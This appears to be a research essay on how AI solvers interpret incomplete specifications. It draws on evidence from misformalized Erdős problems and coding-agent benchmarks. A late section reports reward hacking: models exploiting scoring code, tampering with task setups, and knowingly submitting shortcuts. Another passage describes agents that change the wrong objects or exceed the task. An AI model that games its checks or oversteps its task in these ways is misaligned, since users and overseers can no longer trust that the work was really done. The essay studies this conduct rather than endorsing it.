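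In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that language models do model people in a narrow sense. Their training text contains no direct record of what its writers believed or wanted. But to predict the next word, a model can infer properties of a person likely to have written the text so far, and those properties can then shape what it writes. Andreas surveyed evidence that models of the time inferred communicative intentions, beliefs and goals, though unreliably. A year earlier, OpenAI had reported that its programming model Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs. Codex may have inferred a careless programmer, or it may only have matched the style of the surrounding code.

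A 2025 experiment separated these explanations better. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, so its style cannot explain the difference. The new requests changed the apparent intention behind the code, and the model learned something different from it.

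Ackerman's 2026 tests of mistaken beliefs suggest the same thing, since recent models matched people at modeling what others know. But those models had learned from nearly every kind of human writing, including novels and arguments. None of these experiments shows that learning a technical field's conventions alone would produce the same ability.

Under the hierarchical model, whether knowing conventions already means modeling people might depend on the field. Mathlib's contributors follow common rules for names and style, so a model trained only on Mathlib would gain little by working out who wrote a given file. A model trained on programs by thousands of unconnected programmers would gain much more. Developers who want a solver with a weak model of authors would therefore do better to train it on text whose authors write alike, although such text would also teach it less about how conventions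 vary.

They could also have a capable language model rank the possible readings in advance and give the solver only that fixed ranking, as Pu and colleagues did with regexes. People could inspect the ranking before anyone used it, and it could not adapt to the person reviewing the output. This is feasible for 3,500 regexes, but nobody can list every reading of every English sentence beforehand, so for most specifications some system still has to interpret the request when it arrives.

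## Evidence from mathematics: how often conventions settle what a problem means

Mathematics is a good field for counting how often conventions settle what a problem means, because problems stay in print for decades, experts can compare a solution with the question the author had in mind, and people who translate problems into Lean keep a public record of their corrections.

### What Aletheia misread

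Of Aletheia's answers to the 700 Erdős problems, its verifier passed 212 as possibly correct. Feng and colleagues could not mark 12 of these as right or wrong, in some cases because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the problem Erdős intended. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, but Aletheia's answers to them still show that it had understood the question.

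Feng and colleagues describe what went wrong with the other 50 but don't give a count for each cause. Sometimes Erdős or the website had left something out or copied it wrongly. Most often, the cause was a term with several accepted definitions, such as "convolution" or "completeness". Some definitions call a set of positive integers complete only if every positive integer is a sum of distinct members of the set, while others require this only for all sufficiently large integers. The set {2, 3, 4, …} meets only the weaker definition, because no sum of its members equals 1. A solver who uses the wrong definition can write a valid proof that doesn't answer the intended question.

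Feng and colleagues reached this diagnosis afterwards. Running the agent again with the definitions from Bloom's website in its prompt would test it.

Misread problems are overrepresented among the correct solutions because a misreading often makes a problem easier to solve. These figures therefore don't show that conventions fail four times out of five. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Aletheia misread only 70 of the 700 problems and solved 50 of those, and that it solved 13 of the 630 it read correctly, or about 2%. It would still have 63 correct solutions, 79% of them to the wrong question, but its misreading rate would be only 10%. The only firm figure is a minimum of 50 misreadings in 700 problems, or about 7%, because we don't know how Aletheia interpreted the hundreds of problems it failed to solve.

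The problems may also be unusual. Feng and colleagues suspect that the ones Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. If few people have worked on a problem, few have checked its wording.

A proof checker would not have caught these misreadings. In Justin Asher's discussion thread *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (2026), Joseph Myers pointed out that formalization could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but could do little to show whether the correct ones proved anything interesting. Kevin Barreto, a coauthor of the Aletheia study, had pushed for automatic formalization, but the team decided against it because somebody would have had to verify that each formal statement was right. Another participant, Ralf Stephan, thought that Erdős had unstated assumptions that made his problems consistent and valuable, but that in many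 cases nobody can get an unambiguous statement from his writing alone.

### What contributors to Formal Conjectures had to fix

Stephan's claim is about the text alone, but readers also use their knowledge of the field to interpret it. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of Lean statements, gives some idea of how much that knowledge adds. Contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations in the collection, and the project's developers sorted them by the source of the error.

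| Origin of the fault | Type of error | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Mistakes in Lean's syntax | 9 |
| Translation | Overlooking how Lean represents objects or operations | 103 |
| Translation | Misrepresenting the informal statement | 140 |
| Underspecified text | Unstated conventions | 23 |
| Source text | Changes as the literature repeated a statement | 15 |
| Source text | Mathematical mistakes | 1 |

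Translation accounts for 252 of the errors. Of the remaining 39 errors, 23 (59%) involved unstated conventions, so an expert reader could have supplied what the text left out. In the other 16, the source text was wrong.

The translation errors are not evidence against conventions. In one case, a contributor defined polynomial growth for groups. A group has this property if the number of elements reachable in n steps never exceeds C·nᵈ, for some constants C and d. The contributor required this for every natural number n, which in Lean includes 0. One element is reachable in zero steps, but the bound is 0 whenever d is positive, so no infinite group could qualify. A reviewer who knows what mathematicians mean by polynomial growth can spot the mistake. The same is true of the earlier definition of odd polynomials, which no polynomial could meet. A solver that knew the conventions well could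 probably repair many of the 252 too.

The sample contains only errors that somebody found and fixed, so the 59% does not estimate how often conventions suffice. The sample misses many cases in which convention worked, because when a contributor adds an omitted condition without hesitation, there is no error to record.

It probably misses many failures too. The project regularly runs AI provers on its statements, and an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof often reveals a misformalization. This check doesn't catch an error that turns one hard problem into another. The sample is also small, and about 45% of the statements in the collection come from Erdős problems, whose author may have been less careful than most.

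The developers' audit of the collection avoids part of this bias because it started from a random sample of 100 statements, drawn from the parts that don't contain open problems. It found at least 14 unfaithful statements. Four of these were unprovable as stated, and three weakened the intended claim. The other seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, so a solver that only checked for triviality would have accepted them.

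### From missing conditions to a misstated problem

For a Lean expert who doesn't know the subject, translation errors are the easiest to fix and faults in the source are the hardest. The same is roughly true for a solver that relies on conventions.

Convention easily settles the meaning of Problem 58 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems. Let A and B be sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, and let A + B be the set of sums of a member of A and a member of B. Must A + B include a composite number? On a literal reading, the answer is no. For N = 4, each set needs only two members, and {1, 3} and {2, 4} give the sums 3, 5 and 7, which are all prime. Green was tacitly asking about sufficiently large N, and contributors have since added that condition to the Lean version. A number theorist would assume it without knowing anything about Green,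 because a threshold like N^0.49 describes how the sets grow, and a few small exceptions are of no interest.

Erdős's problem 128 is about graphs, which consist of vertices and edges that join some of them. Suppose a graph has n vertices, and every subgraph on at least half of its vertices has more than n²/50 edges. Must the graph contain a triangle? By the usual definition, a subgraph can leave out edges as well as vertices, so every graph has a subgraph on at least half of its vertices with no edges. The claim that the graph must contain a triangle is then trivially true, because no graph meets the condition.

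Erdős meant induced subgraphs, which keep every edge between the chosen vertices. The non-triviality norm rules out the literal reading, and adding "induced" is the obvious correction, so a solver could again work out the intended meaning from conventions alone. Erdős's original paper uses the full term, which confirms the correction, so the developers acknowledge that they could have classified the case as a reporting error in the source. Reclassifying it would lower the share for conventions from 59% to 56%.

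The source of Problem 918 did contain an error, but conventions are enough to repair it. The problem concerns infinite graphs and their chromatic number, the smallest number of colors needed to color the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same color. The three smallest infinite sizes are ℵ₀ (the size of the set of whole numbers), ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. In 1968 Erdős and András Hajnal asked whether there is a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every induced subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number at most ℵ₀. Erdős left out "at most" when he restated the problem in a paper published the next year.

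No graph can satisfy the later version. If any ℵ₁ of the vertices are colored with ℵ₀ colors, at least one color must cover ℵ₁ vertices, because ℵ₀ groups of at most ℵ₀ vertices contain only ℵ₀ in total. No edge joins two vertices of that color, so they form an induced subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices that needs one color instead of ℵ₀. The contributors noticed the discrepancy only after people on Bloom's website and the AI prover AlphaProof had found trivial solutions. The 1968 paper makes the correction certain, but a reader without it could have guessed "at most", since that is the smallest change that makes the question worth asking.

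In other cases, readers can tell from conventions that a problem is missing conditions, but not exactly which ones. Problem 978 was to determine whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. If one such prime power divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no, so a reader would exclude that case. The corrected version, reached after several attempts at formalization, also requires that k be greater than 3 and not a power of two.

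Problem 728 asks whether there are whole numbers a, b and n for which a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. Both a and b must be greater than εn, for a small fraction ε, and a + b must be greater than n + C log n, for a constant C. As Erdős wrote it, the problem has a one-line answer, which is to let a and b both equal n. Then a!b! and n!(a + b − n)! both equal n!n!, and a + b is 2n, which is greater than n + C log n once n is large.

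The corrected version requires ε to be sufficiently small and adds an upper limit, a + b < n + C′ log n, where C′ > C. This excludes the easy answer, because if a = n, then b < C′ log n, which is less than εn for large n.

A solver would quickly see that Erdős did not mean the literal version, but it would have to choose a repair. The upper limit would exclude the easy answer, but so would requiring a and b to stay well below n. In the simpler problem where a!b! divides n! itself, counting the factors of 2 shows that a + b can exceed n by at most about 2 log₂ n. A number theorist would therefore expect the interesting cases to be those where a + b exceeds n by a multiple of log n. That expectation comes from knowledge of the subject rather than of Erdős. It makes the upper limit the most plausible repair but doesn't prove that he intended it.

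Problem 75 is the hardest because the misstated version doesn't look wrong. Erdős asked for a graph of chromatic number ℵ₁ whose large finite subgraphs all contain big independent sets (sets of vertices with no edges between them). For every ε > 0, a subgraph with n vertices must have an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices once n is large enough. One of his two 1995 papers on the problem omits the condition that the whole graph have only ℵ₁ vertices.

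Aletheia answered this version with a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem shows that there is a graph of chromatic number ℵ₁ in which every subgraph that needs k ≥ 3 colors has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) vertices. A subgraph with n vertices therefore needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colors. For n = 65,536, this is 7 colors, so at least one color covers 9,363 or more vertices, which form an independent set. The number of colors grows so slowly with n that the largest independent set eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for any ε > 0. The argument is correct, but the theorem does not limit the graph to ℵ₁ vertices.

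No convention would have led a solver to the missing condition. The literal version is precise, uses its terms in the standard way, and is hard enough that Aletheia's answer relies on a recent theorem. The deciding evidence is specific to Erdős, who stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi and again in his other 1995 paper. A solver could have found the discrepancy by comparing the three texts, without predicting what Erdős believed or wanted, but nothing in the misstated version gives a reason to compare them. For the same reason, nobody knows how many other published problems contain errors like this.

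### Statements without their context

Textbook statements depend even more on their context. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) extracted about 52,000 theorems, definitions and other entries from 103 graduate textbooks. About 90% of the entries refer to at least one mathematical object that they don't define.

Some of these definitions are peculiar to one book. Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* uses **F** to mean either the real or the complex numbers, while many algebraists use the letter for any field. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* describes a published benchmark's Lean version of one of Axler's exercises, which covered only the complex numbers until other experts corrected it. A solver could avoid this error by reading Axler's definitions, but not by knowing what mathematicians usually mean by the letter.

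The paper introduces FaithAlign, a benchmark that tests whether models can find such mismatches. Four experts in Lean and mathematics annotated 460 pairs of informal and formal statements. They linked each piece of mathematical content in the text to the corresponding Lean code and marked whether the two agreed. About a quarter of the 4,982 links involve the surrounding text, other Lean definitions or an unstated assumption.

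GPT-6 Astra performed best of the eight models, but it found every mismatch in only 34.3% of the unfaithful items. In items with two or more mismatches, it found them all 4.5% of the time. It was much better at judging whether a statement was faithful overall, with an accuracy of 93.1% averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements.

A companion set of 146 items tests cases where the informal context is missing. For 61 of them, the annotators thought that common assumptions still settled whether the formal statement was faithful. The other 85 had at least two reasonable interpretations that led to different verdicts. Because the researchers chose items to get both kinds, these counts don't measure how often conventions suffice in textbooks, but the set does test whether a model notices when conventions aren't enough.

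The defect score in the table is an F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the mismatches and reports few false ones. The last two columns cover the 85 items without a settled meaning.

| Model | Defect score with context | Recognized that context was missing | Correct verdict with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.8% | 28.2% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.7% | 16.5% | 93.7% |
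| Kimi K3 | 38.7% | 8.6% | 94.9% |
| Opus 5 | 31.9% | 2.4% | 94.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 26.4% | 1.6% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.7% | 25.9% | 63.1% |
| GLM-5 | 13.5% | 14.5% | 65.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7.1% | 1.6% | 82.4% |

For each of the 85 items, the researchers also wrote a context that reversed the correct verdict. Astra judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time, so it could apply either interpretation when given it. Without the context, it usually assumed one interpretation and gave a definite verdict. It did this in all three runs for 52 of the 85 items, even though it had judged both versions with context correctly every time.

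One of these items was Euclid's theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Some mathematicians count equilateral triangles as isosceles, but Euclid's definition excludes them. The formal statement included equilateral triangles, and Astra called it faithful in all three runs. That judgment fits the inclusive definition but not Euclid's. Astra did better with an exercise on matrices that didn't specify what kind of numbers the entries were. The Lean version assumed real numbers, and Astra correctly reported every time that it could not tell whether this was right.

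Context helps only if a model can use it. When Patel and colleagues gave two older open models the text near each entry, the models did not translate more entries correctly. The larger model's success rate on definitions fell from 16.7% to 15.2%. In FaithAlign, the eight models failed on average to link about three-quarters of the mismatches that involved context, although they were given the relevant text.

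### Settling the statement in advance

Authors can reduce the need for interpretation by stating which answers they will accept. The Clay Mathematics Institute did this for its $1 million prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Roughly, the question is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description, which lists four statements, A to D, and requires a proof of any one.

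Under statements A and B, solutions always stay smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. Under C and D, solutions can break down, possibly with a smooth outside force. A and C could both be true, because a force might cause a breakdown that would never happen without it.

A solver that followed how specialists talk about the problem might have considered only the unforced case. In a 2014 paper, Tao took version A as the formulation of the problem. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, a September 2026 post on the blog What's new, Tao wrote that a singularity should be possible even without a force. OpenAI gave versions A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others, and that month a group of about 10,000 agents proved C and D.

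The proof leaves A undecided, but it answers the prize question as Fefferman wrote it. Fefferman was "thrilled that the problem was solved," according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Here the literal reading was also the intended one, so OpenAI's agents needed neither conventions nor knowledge of the author to choose a task.

The Lean version of OpenAI's proof uses the statement from *Formal Conjectures*, changing only technical details such as notation. This provides some of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted from an audit, because other people had already written the statement. A solver that writes its own could choose one that misstates the problem in a convenient way.

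Others have started to test AI systems in the same way. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems that Bloom considers significant and difficult, each with a Lean statement that a system must prove or disprove. Fifty of the statements come from *Formal Conjectures*, and Epoch AI used an AI system to write the other 18. Those 18 passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warns that errors may remain and is looking for more experts to check them. The solver no longer has to interpret the problem, but if the people who prepared the statement missed an error like the one in problem 75, it will solve the wrong problem.

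## Evidence from software: what defaults recover and what they miss

In software, a set of tests can define a task much as a Lean statement defines what a prover has to prove. Researchers can therefore measure how well an AI agent copes with an incomplete specification. They take a task that agents can usually do, delete some of its requirements, and score the result against the complete specification. An agent that still passes must have found the missing information elsewhere or guessed it.

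### Three kinds of missing requirement

The request for `median(xs)` leaves out what to do with an empty list, as well as which middle value to choose. An experienced programmer would handle the empty list whoever wrote the request, so this is general engineering practice. If the function has to report an error, project practice may call for a particular error type, which a programmer can find by reading the rest of the code. If the function will run on millions of lists an hour, the author may care more about speed than readability. This is a personal purpose, and a programmer can't learn it from textbooks or from the project unless the author has left some trace of it.

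Engineers draw part of this distinction themselves. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) examined the rules they write for AI agents and found both general best practices and project-specific procedures. Some requirements combine the two. General practice requires a Jinja filter to handle an empty list, but only Jinja's code shows that filters like `first` should return the special "undefined" value. Most experiments classify missing requirements in other ways, so matching their results to these three kinds takes some judgment.

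### General practice

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured what language models do by default. The researchers drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20, rotated so that every requirement appeared in some prompts and not in others. Three models, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, did the tasks.

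Yang and colleagues counted an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98% of outputs met it. The models guessed 41.1% of the unstated requirements. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning a traveler about the weather. Handling an edge case like the empty list is also a conditional requirement, because it matters only for certain inputs.

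Developers seem to be poor judges of what they need to state, since the models guessed 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts without being told them. Stating every requirement isn't a good solution either, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew.

The guesses were also unstable. When developers moved to a newer version of a model, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o, released about three months after the previous version, made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim, though people's expectations of clear writing hardly changed in that time. A model's defaults only approximate a field's conventions, and the approximation can get worse while the conventions stay the same.

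These models are old, and only one of the three tasks concerns software. The researchers also looked for requirements that many developers would share, which favors defaults. So the 41.1% does not estimate how often a current agent would guess what a programmer left out.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 500 real reports of bugs and missing features from 12 Python projects. GPT-4o shortened each report so that a reader would understand the general problem but lack the details needed to solve it. Each model worked from the short version alone, from the short version with a simulated user to question, and from the full report. Every model did significantly better with the simulated user than with the short version alone, and better still with the full report.

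General knowledge sometimes made up for missing details. One shortened report was about how a program interprets two-digit years in web dates. Qwen 3 Coder's response cited a common rule from the POSIX standard, by which 69–99 means 1969–1999 and 00–68 means 2000–2068. It also mentioned that many systems use a sliding 50-year window instead. The model's fix was correct, though it had to choose among several conventions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that models may have seen some of these problems in training, in which case a good guess may reflect memorization.

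Boundary cases remain difficult in larger projects. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 480 programs from descriptions averaging 276 tokens, compared with 6,764 for the full specifications. The agents could put up to 16 questions to a simulated user. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 48.5% of the tests that it could obtain as examples, but only 35.5% of a separate set covering boundary values and other unusual inputs. GPT-5.5 passed 50.3% and 32.8%, respectively. Missing conventions explain only part of this gap, since unusual inputs are harder to handle even with a complete specification.

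Sometimes a model can follow general practice but doesn't do so unprompted. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) used two benchmarks that test code for security, though their task descriptions cover only what the program should do. When the researchers gave the agent the relevant security requirements, the same model wrote more secure code on both benchmarks.

Agents also have their own habits. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) summarizes work by Hora and Robbes on mocks, which are stand-ins that let programmers test one part of a program without running the rest. Agents added mocks in 36% of the commits that changed tests, compared with 26% for other contributors. An agent that relies on its defaults may therefore depart from common practice even where practitioners largely agree.

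### Project practice

A coding agent normally has access to the whole project, so it could look up most project conventions. He and colleagues tested whether agents do this by giving three inexpensive models 121 programming tasks from six Python projects and checking the results against 160 of the projects' norms. The table shows how often the models followed the norms when they had the project but no additional guidance.

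| Norms | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the code behaves | 96.5% | 94.8% | 87.6% |
| What a contribution includes, such as tests and a changelog entry | 33.8% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| All norms that the task description omitted | 52.1% | 50.1% | 43.4% |

The models mostly respected norms about behavior, which are hard to violate without breaking something. They did much worse on the work that should accompany a change. When asked to extend a Jinja filter, Qwen wrote tests, updated the documentation and passed all 171 functional checks, but didn't add the required changelog entry.

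Some omissions were more serious than a missing changelog. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, repairs certain malformed characters before encoding them, and a comment in the code explains why. DeepSeek added a new way to encode text in chunks but left out the repair. Its code passed all 18 functional checks but would have failed on malformed text.

DeepSeek had the best result of the three models, with only 3.3% of its solutions passing every functional test and every applicable norm check. RepoNorm's list of norms raised compliance with the unstated norms to only 50–61%. Stronger models might do better, but *Do They Do as They Are Told?* cites a study of real projects in which agents' contributions needed substantial revision to meet local conventions.

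More capable models find some project information by themselves. In the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the simulated user could tell an agent which files to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of problems when it obtained this information and 37.9% when it didn't. Its successor, Sonnet 4, solved 67.2% with the information and 60.8% without it. The models chose when to ask, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that the newer model could usually find the files without help.

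In other cases the project doesn't contain an answer. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of programming benchmarks, found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE collection. It counted a prompt as underspecified if it omitted a requirement that most models with passing solutions also skipped. One task was to add alerts to the monitoring tool Updo, including a counter of successful checks after a failure. When the service recovers, the counter could keep the number of checks that led to the recovery, or return to zero. Programmers could reasonably do either, so a solution isn't necessarily defective if it fails a test that expects one of them.

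### Personal purpose

The shade of blue that somebody wants in a spreadsheet is even harder to infer. One office task used in *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked for sky blue header cells and gave the exact color code. The researchers then deleted the color, leaving only a request to change the background. An agent can't infer the missing shade from any spreadsheet convention.

The researchers sorted deletions by whether they removed part of the goal, a constraint, an input or the surrounding context. On code repair tasks, four models solved an average of 91% of complete versions and 73% of incomplete versions within three attempts. The average success rate was 61% for deletions from goals, 75% for constraints, 84% for inputs and 81% for context, although only about a dozen tasks lacked context. An agent can often find a missing file by searching, but searching is less likely to reveal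 what result the author wanted.

The 73% depends on which tasks the researchers selected. They chose a mix of deletions that made agents fail every time and deletions that made little difference. Before making that selection, they had tried 233 deletions on office tasks, and agents reliably filled in the missing detail for only 15. That rate is too low as a general estimate, because the method favored details that looked important and hard to guess.

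In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored whether agents finished a task separately from whether they obeyed its restrictions. They ran five models on 48 tasks with four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Across 20,160 runs, the instructions were either complete or had a vague or missing goal, context or constraint. These are the results for complete instructions and for missing information.

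| Missing information | Finished the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents without a goal mostly failed to finish, partly because some stopped to ask a question that nobody answered. Agents without the constraints finished as often as usual, but in 2,880 runs none of them both finished and kept to the restrictions. Agents given a vague constraint succeeded in 33.7% of runs.

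The zero partly reflects the study's design. The researchers supplied tools that could reach forbidden material and scored agents against rules no longer in the instructions. A careful engineer might follow general practice and leave a password file alone without being told to, but could hardly guess that a particular user had put an ordinary-looking profile off limits.

Users can also leave it unclear which object they mean, since a phrase like "the old one" might fit several. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, varied the instructions for 69 routine operations, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, while keeping the environment and the correct action the same. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which agents acted, depending on the agent and model, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Unclear targets were the main cause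 of wrong choices, and the agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake would affect a shared system.

None of these experiments tests whether an agent can tell that a particular author values speed over readability. They mostly delete facts, such as a file name, a color or a prohibition, because a program can check whether an agent has restored them. An author's priorities are harder to score, since two programs can both pass the tests while only one suits the author. Evidence on personal purpose is therefore much weaker than evidence on general and project practice, and a high score on these benchmarks is little evidence that an agent understands an author's purpose.

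*PersonaCodeBench* (2026) tests coding agents with simulated users who have different working conditions, and checks, for example, whether an agent got permission before editing files. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tries to extract a developer's preferences from past sessions, where they are mixed with one-off corrections and the demands of particular tasks. Neither paper shows how often an author's purpose conflicts with convention.

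### Knowing what was meant and not doing it

Agents don't always meet the requirements they know about. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 uncovered 73.7% of the hidden requirements by asking questions and Opus 4.8 uncovered 69.6%, yet Opus passed slightly more tests overall. On a smaller set of projects, the researchers gave agents all the available answers before they started. Four of the six models still did worse than when they were given a complete, well-organized specification.

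Lack of skill can't explain every such failure. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code or tampered with task setups to get impossibly high scores. METR concluded that the models understood what users wanted. The models showed awareness that their behavior didn't match what users wanted, and they disavowed cheating when asked.

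One of METR's tasks was to speed up a program that trains a language model. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a forum post, describes ten runs of OpenAI's o3 on this task. An automated judge classified all ten as reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its score without doing the intended work. In one message o3 wrote, "Real training is unnecessary for scoring". The post's author suspected that the model had misunderstood the task. The message shows that o3 distinguished training from scoring, but not that it knew the user cared about the training.

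A later disavowal isn't conclusive either, because a model can recognize cheating when asked about it without having considered it while working. What agents write during a task is better evidence. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents had submitted a reward hack. In 291 of them (42.7%), the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113 (16.6%), the agent questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the result anyway.

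The 113 runs are the clearest cases in which an agent had reason to think its solution wasn't what the user wanted. The 291 are harder to interpret, since an agent might believe that the user wanted the highest score by any means. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's review *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a similar result, in which models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of reward hacking episodes, often treating the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Better interpretation of what users want might prevent some of those episodes, but the institute also found many cases from 2026 that looked deliberate and premeditated.

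*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compares the problem to a child playing Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a larger disk may never go on a smaller one. A child who has heard the rules may still break them by accident. The models in the study acknowledged the rules of a game in their reasoning, dismissed the legitimate ways to play, and then cheated. Once a model had cheated in a game, it almost always cheated again. The quoted reasoning is a selection of examples, so it doesn't show how common this is, but it is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

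A little arithmetic shows why better interpretation is not enough. Let U mean that a solver understands the task and W that it does what the author wanted. Leaving aside lucky successes,

P(W) = P(U) × P(W | U).

If a solver understands 70% of tasks and acts on its understanding 60% of the time, it does what the author wanted in 42% of cases. Understanding 90% of tasks would raise that to 54%, and understanding all of them would raise it to only 60%.

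It makes no difference whether the understanding comes from conventions or from the author. The convention that a program should solve the problem, and not merely satisfy its tests, is among the most settled in programming. An author who wrote it down would be telling the solver something it could already have inferred. METR tried several changes to its instructions, but according to the forum post, none helped much.

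An agent that exploits scoring code is, in effect, reading the code literally and treating it as the whole specification. Training can encourage this, because developers often reward models for passing automatic checks. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that if an agent can run its checker while it works, a passing score doesn't show that it built what the user asked for. Developers can hide some tests from the agent, but those tests will cover only the requirements somebody thought to write down.

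## Which misreadings do more harm, and whether safety improves

Two solvers that misread specifications equally often can do different amounts of harm, partly because different people can catch their errors. When a solver wrongly follows convention, its work looks normal. Any statistician would approve a `median` function that averages the two middle values, and only someone who knew about the product lookup would object. Work that misjudges the author's intentions may look normal only to the author. For example, a solver that has seen an author use `median_low` in three programs might use it again in a report on exam scores. A colleague would probably ask why, but an author used to `median_low` might not notice.

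The harm also depends on what the solver assumes about how people communicate, and some wrong assumptions cost more than others.

### Mistaking ordinary behavior for teaching

Milli and Dragan compared two assumptions a robot can make about the person it learns from. A "literal" human simply pursues a goal, while a "pedagogic" human acts to show an observer what the goal is. A literal robot assumes that people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that they are teaching it. In one example, a robot watches a person stay on the pavement and has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. A pedagogic robot concludes that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have crossed it to show that it was allowed. A literal robot is less sure, since the person might have taken the pavement anyway.

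Let H₀ and H₁ stand for the literal and pedagogic human, R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pedagogic robot, and U(H, R) for the payoff that a pair receives. In any common-payoff game, meaning one in which both players always get the same payoff,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ cannot do better with H₁.
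- H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with R₀, because the pedagogic human adapts to the literal robot.
- R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with H₀.

A robot that wrongly assumes people are teaching it never does better than one that wrongly assumes they are not. This result requires the robot to respond perfectly to the kind of human it assumes, but the actual human can be irrational in any way that doesn't make teaching worse than not teaching.

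The median request illustrates the ranking, using invented numbers. Half of all authors want the lower middle value and half want the average, and each supplies one example. Authors who want the average always give an odd-length list. Authors who want the lower middle value give an even-length list half the time if they aren't thinking about the solver, and always if they are trying to teach it. The right function is worth 10 and the wrong one 2. The solver can also ask the author, which guarantees the right function but takes time, so the result is worth 8.

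An example of even length shows whether the author wants the lower value or the average. After an example of odd length, a literal solver gives the lower value a probability of 1/3. Averaging would then have an expected payoff of about 7.3, so the solver asks. A pedagogic solver takes the odd length as proof that the author wants the average, and doesn't ask. The average payoffs are as follows.

| Solver | Authors who are teaching | Authors who are not |
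|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | 10 | 8 |
| Literal | 9 | 8.5 |

The pedagogic solver does best when its assumption is right and worst when it is wrong.

To test the theorem on real behavior, Milli and Dragan used data other researchers had collected from 60 people. Each person moved through a grid toward a goal worth 10 points, crossing orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each color was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch them and then play on a separate grid, and that they would also earn the learner's points. This second group was more likely to visit several safe colors, and sometimes looped over safe tiles repeatedly. The robots had to infer the rules from these demonstrations.

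As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot did better in simulations where the humans followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the real teachers must have departed from the model.

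Not everyone in the teaching group matched the pedagogic model, which fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When the researchers simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot still scored higher, so the real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

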